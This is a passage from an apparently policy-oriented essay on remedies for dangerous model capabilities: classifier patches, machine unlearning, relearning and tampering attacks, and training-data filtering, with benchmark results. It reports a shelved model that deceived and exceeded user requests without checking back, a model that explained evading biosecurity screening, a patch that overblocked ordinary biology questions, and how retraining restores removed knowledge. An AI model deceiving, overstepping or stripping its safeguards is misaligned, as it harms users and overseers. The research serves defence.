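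The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour Amazon had reported. The repair therefore took at most about 18 days, including time for negotiation.

Within days, users complained that Fable 5 now blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Anthropic said it would try to get better at separating misuse from legitimate requests over the following weeks. The company could quickly make the model safe enough for the government by blocking too much, but then had to restore lawful uses more slowly. A safe harbor that punished only missed dangers would encourage developers to overblock and give them no reason to restore those uses. However, unlike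 most hosts, developers lose paying customers when they block too much.

### A model that OpenAI never released

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so this was not a withdrawal of a model already in use. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement to the press that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the problems appeared in internal testing.

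This was not a takedown, because no outsider sent a notice, no customer lost a model, and the problem was the model's own behavior rather than help it might give a criminal. The case does show how much less disruptive it is to stop a model before anyone depends on it. OpenAI's customers kept GPT-6 Astra, and seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When a patch fixes only the example

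Patching is a credible form of takedown for a hosted model because one change can reach every user and the developer can watch for attempts to get around it. But a patch normally suppresses a capability without removing it. When SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, it scored 69.8% on a task that the protected versions refused entirely. The protection lasts only as long as the developer maintains it and keeps the weights from being stolen.

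The easiest patch to write is one that blocks the prompts in the notice. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report, a narrower claim than that Fable 5 can no longer help with cyberattacks. Before launch, the company worked with governments and outside testers for thousands of hours without finding a general way past its safeguards. It expects that somebody will eventually find one, and it relies on monitoring to catch that person.

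A partial refusal can also be mistaken for a fix. In some of SecureBio's tests, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still explained how to evade the checks. A tester who looked only for that sequence would have passed those answers, even though a user could apply the advice to the dangerous sequence. Tests of a patch should therefore cover the whole task described in the notice.

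If a patch sends blocked requests to another model, that model must be safe too. Fable 5 passes blocked hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Yet Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.8 could find the flaw that Amazon's researchers found and write an attack for it. If so, the patch satisfied the government, but Anthropic's customers could still have used that ability unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped them. A notice about a capability should probably apply to every model the company offers, including the copies it sells through other companies' cloud services.

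A valid notice should also apply to later versions of the model. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused all of SecureBio's screening requests with the classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. OpenAI already tests new models against bypasses found in older ones. A law could require this as a kind of stay-down, in which the developer keeps the test from each valid notice and runs it again before every release.

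A patch can't take back answers that users have already received, but a developer can use its records to find out who received them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses. The biologist found the problem a month after release, when the records from the first days would soon be deleted. A developer should have to preserve the relevant records as soon as it receives a credible notice, before it decides whether the notice is right.

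## Whether unlearning removes a capability from the weights

Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge that a patch leaves in the weights. If it worked perfectly, the developer in the biologist's case could answer her notice with a version of the model that couldn't help anyone grow the pathogen, however they prompted or retrained it.

Unlearning can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so it is most useful for a hosted model or for an open-weight model whose developer learns of the problem before release.

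### Retraining without the data

Exact unlearning produces the model the developer would have had without training on the chosen data. The simplest method is to delete the data and retrain from random weights. Researchers often call this the gold standard (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

Retraining a model from scratch is too expensive to do for every notice. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. If one processor does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $9 million. The largest models cost far more, and the developer would also have to repeat the later training that turns a raw model into a useful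 assistant. The developer could collect notices and retrain once for all of them, but the reported capabilities would stay available in the meantime.

Some methods organise the original training so that a later removal needs less retraining. A developer can't apply them to a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3.

### Knowledge that nobody taught the model

Even a developer with unlimited money would have to decide which training documents to delete. The biologist's notice contains prompts and answers but doesn't identify the documents that made those answers possible.

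Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still generate a recognisable Mickey because the data included people's personal photographs of Mickey Mouse figures. Similarly, a model could derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and removing that knowledge would make the model much less useful to students.

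For a pathogen, the developer would have to choose whether to delete papers on that organism, on its relatives, or on laboratory methods that work for many viruses. Deleting too few papers may leave the capability in place, while deleting a broad set removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

Users can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. A user can paste in a virology paper and ask the model to explain it, even if the developer deleted that paper from the training data. A model that can search the web might find the paper without the user's help.

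Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) think in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning suits privacy best, because a person's records are specific and identifiable. A capability is harder to remove, since a model that has lost a particular hacking technique might rebuild it from basic programming concepts.

Both papers rely on examples and reasoning here, so they don't measure how often a model would manage this. Doing so should become easier as models get better at reasoning. The experiments described below may understate the problem because they mostly used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which are much weaker than the best current ones.

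### Changing the trained weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. The developer assembles a forget set, for example papers on dangerous biology, and a retain set of ordinary text. It then looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*F*(*θ*) + *λR*(*θ*)

*F* is the forget loss, which falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. *R* is the retain loss, which rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. *λ* sets the balance between them. A high *λ* protects the model's general ability but tends to leave more of the dangerous knowledge in the model.

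The simplest forget loss is the ordinary prediction error with its sign reversed. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that makes the model predict the forget set worse, a method called gradient ascent. Because prediction error has no upper limit, training keeps pushing the weights hard even after the model can no longer predict a passage, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject.

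Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed a loss that avoids this runaway. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) compares the model with its original version. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives to a passage in the forget set, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

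(2/*β*) × log(1 + *r*^*β*)

where *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. Reducing *r* reduces the loss, so training makes the passage less likely. The strength of the push, compared with gradient ascent, is 2*r*^*β*/(1 + *r*^*β*). At the start *r* is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With *β* at 0.1, the push has dropped to 18% of gradient ascent's by the time the passage is ten billion times less likely than it was. That sounds extreme, but a passage of 100 fragments gets there when each fragment becomes about 21% less likely.

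Zhang and colleagues tested negative preference optimisation (NPO) on a model that had memorised biographies of 200 invented authors. With earlier methods, it was hard to remove even 10% of the biographies without ruining the model, whereas NPO gave reasonable results when removing 50%.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) interferes with the model's internal calculations instead of its predictions. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. A developer applying RMU goes through these steps:

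1. It picks a layer partway through the model and a random direction *u*, which it keeps fixed.
2. It feeds in hazardous text *x* and reads off the representation *h*(*x*) at that layer.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖², the squared distance between the representation and a point far along the random direction. The number *c* sets how far.
4. It feeds in ordinary text as well, and penalises any change from the representations that the original model produced.

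After this training, hazardous text produces activations close to noise at the chosen layer, and the later layers can extract little from them. RMU takes little compute because it changes only a few layers, but *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for disturbing the whole representation instead of only the features that carry the dangerous knowledge.

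RMU probably doesn't remove much. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes a large part of its effect to noise the model adds when it detects a hazardous subject. On that account, RMU works partly like a filter built into the weights. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing data, so that it has no influence on the weights, from suppressing outputs, so that the model is less likely to output what it has learned. They classify most unlearning methods for language models as output suppression.

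### A test for hazardous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues, who invented RMU, also created the most widely used test of whether unlearning has worked on dangerous subjects. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

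Publishing real instructions for weapons would have defeated the purpose, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is close to it, or forms one component of it. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues argue that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a high score doesn't prove the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Researchers usually also report the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, to show how much general knowledge it has kept.

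Multiple-choice tests can make unlearning look more effective than it is. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods on one small Llama 3 model. RMU and NPO both lowered the WMDP biology score to near chance, but the MMLU score was 60% after RMU and only 46% after NPO. When the researchers asked for written answers to the same hazardous questions, the original model gave the right content 70% of the time, the RMU version 16% and the NPO version 2%.

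NPO seems to do best on that measure, but mainly because it damaged the model's ability to write. The model answered one question about synthesising virus genomes by repeating a meaningless string. A tester who checked only the hazardous questions would have given the damaged model the better mark. Fan and colleagues rated RMU the best of the twelve methods for its balance between what it suppressed and what it kept.

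Newer methods keep improving on these scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU, with slightly higher MMLU scores, on models with up to 34 billion weights. But a low WMDP score right after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge is permanently gone.

### Sixteen steps

Che, Casper and colleagues (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025) applied eight leading unlearning methods to the same small Llama 3 model, then tried to recover the dangerous biology knowledge. They used five kinds of attack that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or internal calculations. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the original model and five of the methods. The last column gives a conversation score, which shows whether the model can still write sensibly.

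| Method | WMDP score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

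Within 16 steps, further training undid every unlearning method that left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood the training, but it left the model with such a low conversation score that hardly anyone would want to use it.

A model is unlikely to learn this much biology from nothing in 16 steps, so the knowledge was probably still there. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence, from models that classify pictures. After approximate unlearning, the models correctly classified about 50% of the pictures they were supposed to have forgotten. Further training that included none of those pictures raised this to nearly 100%, so the information had only been hidden. Exact unlearning, which retrains a model from scratch without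 the pictures, did remove the information, and accuracy stayed at 50% after the same further training.

A test on language models had a similar result to the work on picture classifiers. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store phone numbers and other details of invented people in randomly chosen weights, so that they could check whether unlearning methods changed those weights. The leading methods mostly missed them. The models' answers suggested that the details were gone, but they could still be recovered. When the researchers applied a simple method to exactly the right weights, it erased the details and made them much harder to recover.

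Real developers have no such map. They might be able to control where information is stored during training, but that is different from repairing a finished model. A phone number is also a much simpler target than the ability to troubleshoot a virology experiment.

Unlearned knowledge can return without anyone trying to recover it. Fan and colleagues found that retraining unlearned models on mathematics or film reviews also weakened the unlearning, though less than retraining on the dangerous subject. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could therefore restore part of a hazardous capability by accident. Compressing the weights to save memory can also bring back unlearned knowledge. In one of their tests, compression raised an NPO model's score for recalling unlearned books from 2 to 30 out of 100, although it didn't restore the hazardous biology knowledge.

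These results are about knowledge, whereas TamperBench's are about willingness to answer, but the two kinds of protection fail in much the same way.

### Why the knowledge returns, and sturdier methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They looked at how a model's representations vary across texts. Most of the variation lies along a few directions, called dominant components, which many texts share. The rest is spread over many minor components, which are more specific to individual texts.

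They found that unlearning mainly shifts the dominant components. Those are also the easiest to shift back, since almost any related text pushes on them. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along direction *k* that *T* steps of retraining reverse is approximately

1 − exp(−*aσ*²*T*)

where *σ*² is the amount of variation along that direction and *a* is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times as much variation as another. When retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 3% along the second. The formula implies that enough retraining would eventually reverse both, though Xiao and colleagues give a further argument that the minor components never come back reliably.

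The proposed remedy, Minor Component Unlearning, subtracts the dominant components from each representation before calculating the forget loss, so training has to act on the remaining components. The test questions covered facts that did not appear in the retraining material, so any gain after retraining had to come from knowledge still in the weights. The original model scored 64.0% on hazardous biology. RMU cut this to 26.7%, but retraining brought it back to 49.8%. The best combination of methods cut it to 22.8%, and retraining raised it only to 26.4%, close to guessing. General knowledge barely changed, with the MMLU score falling from 65.1% to 64.5%.

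This is a large improvement, and it counts against Bogen and colleagues' prediction that unlearning techniques were unlikely to get much better soon, but minor components account for only part of it. Adding the new technique to plain RMU lowered the score after retraining by about one point, to 48.7%. Most of the gain on biology came from an existing method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, which removes the dominant components from the weight updates themselves. The results also come from the method's own designers.

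*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, November 2026) presents BECON, a method designed to slow retraining. It shapes the model so that the error on harmful material is nearly flat around the released weights. Retraining follows the slope of the error, so each step achieves little. After relearning with 60 samples, a model unlearned with NPO alone went from 26% to 63% on the WMDP biology test, where pure guessing scores 25%. A model treated with both NPO and BECON finished at 36%. The paper reports these results as unlearning effectiveness, defined as one minus the test score.

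Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful retraining but does not prevent it. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, 52.5% of answers were harmful after the longest retraining with BECON, compared with about 55% with two older defences. The delay might discourage a casual user but would do little against someone prepared to spend a couple of days retraining the model.

### Damage to useful knowledge

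Barez and colleagues point out that a model that has unlearned information about a type of security flaw may also fail to avoid that flaw when it writes code. Unlearning might also make the model worse at recognising dangerous requests, since that requires some knowledge of the danger. Developers can pair a hosted model with a separate classifier that detects such requests, but an open-weight model usually runs on its own.

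They also speculate that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might output another that is harder to detect. This possibility is another reason to test the whole task.

Repeated notices would make the damage worse, because each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have weakened. If each notice removed 1% of the model's remaining useful ability, 50 notices would leave it with 0.99^50, or about 61%. The developer could avoid some of this by keeping the original weights and unlearning all the reported subjects together after each notice, but the total loss would still grow with the number of subjects. The developer would also have to keep testing old subjects, since unlearning a new one might restore capabilities removed earlier.

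Taking down one film for copyright infringement doesn't affect other films, but unlearning in response to a careless or dishonest notice would make the model slightly worse for everyone. This is another reason to have an independent laboratory reproduce the notice's finding before unlearning begins.

### Unlearning a hosted model

The retraining results seem much less damaging to the case for unlearning when a model is hosted, because users can't change its weights. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning with this setting in mind. Someone who tricks an ordinary model into ignoring its safeguards can get all the harmful knowledge it contains, but an unlearned model should contain little of it.

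Che and colleagues' results mostly support them. Under the best prompt attack, the original model scored 75%, but it scored only 34% after RMU and 28% after Representation Rerouting. Those last two scores are close to guessing, yet retraining undid both methods within 16 steps, which suggests that hidden knowledge can be hard to reach by asking questions.

There are three reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The attacks were automated searches for a single prompt that would work on every question, and a patient expert might do better over a long conversation. A model can also score low on multiple-choice questions and still give correct information in writing. The model that Fan and colleagues treated with Erasure of Language Memory gave the right content in 38% of its written answers. Finally, some developers let customers retrain hosted models through an online service, which would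 give those models the same weakness as open weights. A developer that relied on unlearning would have to close that service for the model or screen what customers submit.

Che and colleagues found that retraining gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can extract. In 64 of the 65 models they tested, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. In 60 of the 65, it recovered at least as much as a private attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute. A certifier with access to a hosted model's weights could therefore use retraining to look for harmful knowledge that a search through prompts might miss. But if a rule required hosted models to pass such a test, nearly every current unlearning method would fail, including ones that held up well against prompts.

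Weaker unlearning seems good enough as one layer of protection for a hosted model. It is quick to apply. Fan and colleagues ran each method for only 125 steps, so most of the time would go into assembling the forget set and testing the result. After the biologist's notice, the developer could tighten its classifier within days and replace the model with an unlearned version some weeks later.

Li and colleagues would keep the unrestricted model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, and give everyone else the unlearned one. This fits well with identity checks and means lawful experts lose less when the developer removes too much. But the original weights still exist on the developer's servers, where a thief or a dishonest employee could take them.

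Bogen and colleagues want regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, since no unlearning method is guaranteed to work perfectly. That standard is sensible for privacy and copyright, where one leaked phone number or copied picture usually does limited harm. For capabilities related to pathogens, it could protect a developer that followed every recommended step but still published weights that let anyone recover the capability in an afternoon. A law could accept reasonable efforts for a hosted model, whose developer can try again if the unlearning fails, and require an open-weight model to pass a retraining test before release.

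## Building models so that a capability is absent or removable

Retraining a large model from scratch without the dangerous text costs millions of dollars, but leaving the text out the first time costs far less. Several teams have tested leaving it out, as well as ways to train a model so that a chosen subject is easy to remove later. When somebody trains these models further on the missing subject, the models regain it more slowly than models that had it removed by unlearning after training. But the developer has to choose the subject before training, usually long before an outsider could find a problem and send a notice.

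### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A classifier then checks the rest and removes those that are actually about hazardous biology. A page of advice on covering coughs to stop pathogens from spreading would therefore stay in.

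The strictest version deleted every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents from pretraining, the long main phase in which a model learns from general text, and 9.36% from a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and language outside biology.

A full run of the two-stage filter took about a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per processor-hour. At the same rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would cost about $160,000, while retraining a 70-billion-weight model on them after a notice would cost about $9 million.

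The team then attacked the models by retraining them on hazardous biology papers. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal calculations when it detects the hazardous subject.

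Ten thousand steps still takes little computation. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training on 300 million tokens would keep one processor busy for about nine hours and cost $17. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. It suggests that finding good training text may be harder, since experts had to assemble the hazardous papers used in the attack, and real weapons instructions would be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much this would slow an attacker.

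Like unlearning, filtering can't stop a model from using the missing knowledge when a user supplies it in the prompt. Researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well once the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. Filtering should still help against someone who doesn't know which paper to look for.

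Filtering also works better on some subjects than on others. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably make a model harder to turn toxic again, probably because a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or compliant, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from the research so far that filtering training data can give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes only a niche topic. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The finding about niche topics is a problem for a system based on notices, because a notice about one pathogen identifies a niche topic. A developer that wanted lasting protection might have to remove much of the surrounding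 field.

### Filtering individual tokens

A document about one subject often contains a few sentences about another. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep such passages or remove the whole document.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter each token separately. The method has two versions: loss masking, where the model reads the unwanted tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, and removal, where a placeholder replaces them so the model never sees them.

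The models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject. They tried to remove the models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

To measure the effect, the researchers calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, token removal had the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but did not affect their scores in other subjects.

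Rathi and Radford then retrained the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. For models with 1.8 billion weights, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU. It took three times as many after loss masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

The gap between RMU and filtering grew with the size of the model. Every method became easier to undo in larger models, relative to the amount of original training, but RMU weakened fastest. If this continues, unlearning after a notice will compare even worse with filtering in the largest models, which are the most likely to have dangerous capabilities. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn the subject from the few passages that the filter misses.

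Token removal made the model better at recognising questions it should refuse, though one might expect a model that knows nothing about a subject to be worse at this. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did much worse and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

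Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model only learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar. It was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make it refuse questions about one but answer those about the other.

Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and the filter became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added a few more errors. A developer can compensate by deleting anything that looks remotely medical, but the model then also loses more useful knowledge.

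### Weights reserved for one subject

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model learn the dangerous subject but confine it to weights that the developer can delete afterwards. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer. In their main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. Training then depends on how a classifier has labelled the text:

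- Text on the chosen subject changes only the reserved weights. In the training formula *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, the program sets ∂*L*/∂*w* to zero for all the others.
- When the model reads text that is clearly about something else, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

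After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, and most of what the model knew about the subject goes with them.

The method works well even when some articles are mislabelled. If an ordinary filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as it would from any other. With this method, the reserved weights have already specialised in biology, so an unlabelled biology article changes them far more than an article on another subject would. Much of what the model learns from the article therefore ends up in the weights that the developer will delete.

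Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to delete. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked into the other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

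They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved some of the weights for biology. Deleting those weights reduced the model's performance on biology more than filtering did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. But the model needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability, which would add about $500,000 to a $9 million training run.

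Restoring the deleted biology knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, the same as with the stricter filter, while a model treated with RMU needed only 50. The advantage over filtering is therefore that the developer can be less careful with labels and keep more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could help anyone with a task.

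This method is the closest to designing a model for takedown. One training run produces two models, a complete one for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else. If the biologist's notice concerned a hosted model with weights reserved for virology, the developer could set those weights to zero in minutes and test the result over the following days, whereas ordinary unlearning would probably take weeks.

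Reserving weights in advance would not work for a capability outside every subject the developer chose. Choosing broad subjects would help somewhat, because weights reserved for all of virology might hold knowledge about a pathogen that nobody had listed, but deleting them would also remove the model's ability to help with vaccines. A capability that combines ordinary chemistry with ordinary engineering might not be concentrated in any one set of reserved weights. Each of these experiments reserved weights for a single subject, so it is unclear how many subjects one model could keep separate.

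If a developer releases a complete open-weight model, everyone who downloads it also gets the reserved weights. The developer could publish instructions for deleting them, but anyone who wanted the capability would ignore the instructions. To keep the capability from such people, the developer would have to delete the reserved weights before release, and a later notice could not require the developer to do anything more.

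### Suppression during training

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, tends to ruin a model when applied after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that it does much less damage when mixed into ordinary training. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Ordinary training may limit the damage by reinforcing useful predictions while the ascent steps push against medical ones.

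The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took for each model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. RMU starts from the filtered model.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
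| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Compared with document filtering alone, suppression tripled the retraining needed in the smallest model and increased it 20-fold in the largest. The largest model predicted general text about as well as the unfiltered one, although it lost some knowledge of biology.

The absolute numbers are much less reassuring, because an attacker could process 2.09 million tokens on the largest model in about half a minute on one processor. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small and that every method they tested eventually failed.

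Document filtering withstood 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but only 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's study, which may be because the models and tests differed. The *Deep Ignorance* models were larger and were tested on questions about hazardous biology. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, and a model can probably improve at that partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. When they continued the attack and asked medical questions instead, the suppressed model stayed behind the document-filtered one, but token filtering had caught up with it by the end.

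A law could not simply require a model to withstand a certain number of tokens, because the result depends so much on what the tester measures. Comparisons within one experiment are more informative, and the next table gives them for the largest model in each study.

| Method used during training | Retraining withstood, compared with a later fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Over 10 times the best later safeguards in one study, 1.5 times RMU in another | 8% to 9% of documents in the first study |
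| Token removal | 13 times RMU | Slightly weaker biology |
| Reserved weights | 7 times RMU | 5% to 6% more computing power |
| Filtering with suppression | 14 times RMU | Weaker biology, plus the extra training steps |

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names control of the training data as one of the two most important safety techniques for open-weight models, along with audits in which testers have full access to the model. The paper adds that some large developers have reported looking into filtering training data, but that little is publicly known about their methods or how well they work.

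In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported that its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

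It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

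The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so it would make little difference to an attacker.

This tested filtering only partly, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 without repeating the pretraining, so anything the base had learned about security was still there. But K3, with the same base, solved only a third of the tasks. The released model gained nearly 48 percentage points from later training that was supposed to contain no security material. Unless the filter missed a lot of that material, most of the gain came from general practice, especially in programming.

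This is plausible, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the code handles unexpected input, write a program and correct it when it fails. Customers pay for coding models that can do these things. Filtering can remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that reasons well about code may be able to work out an attack for itself.

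Rathi and Radford acknowledge the same gap in their own method. Their classifier finds text about a subject, but some of the text that makes a model better at that subject may never mention it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking at all, because offensive hacking is so closely tied to defensive work.

The ability to help with pathogen work is probably harder to remove from a model than medical facts, but easier to remove than hacking skill. Much of the work depends on specific facts in a fairly small literature, which a filter can find. But working out why an experiment failed depends more on general scientific reasoning, which a developer wouldn't want to remove. The biology and medicine experiments mostly tested models' knowledge of facts, so the results may overstate how much filtering would reduce the help a strong model gives.

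Moonshot said it didn't want open-weight models to advance the limits of what AI can do in hacking, a more modest goal than making the model unable to hack. It also said K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models. It reported that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers could already download a slightly better model. Anyone filing a notice about K3.1 Pro would therefore struggle to show that the model added much to what was available, even though it solved four-fifths of the tasks.

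### What is left to do after a notice

When the biologist's notice arrives a month after release, the developer can't filter text that the model has already learned from. It can add the relevant papers to the filter for its next model, but that model may be months away.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried starting suppression 60% of the way through training their model with 521 million weights. The model then withstood 16 times as much retraining as one protected by document filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when suppression began at the start, though it lost more biology knowledge. This suggests that a developer that had saved a copy of its model at the 60% point might be able to respond to a notice by repeating only the last 40% of training.

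For the $9 million model, this would still cost about $3.6 million, and it might not work. The models in that experiment had never trained on the filtered documents, but the developer's saved copy would already have learned from them. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a large model trained without filtering could retain the knowledge despite the suppression.

Planning ahead can also fail. Casper and colleagues note that developers may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter hasn't worked, and may then have to start again.

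The remedies that best withstand retraining therefore have to be chosen before release, and mostly before or during training, when nobody has sent a notice. If a safe harbor depended only on how developers responded to notices, it would give them no reason to pay for these remedies, so the law would have to reward that work separately.

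## Whether protection would make developers more careful or less

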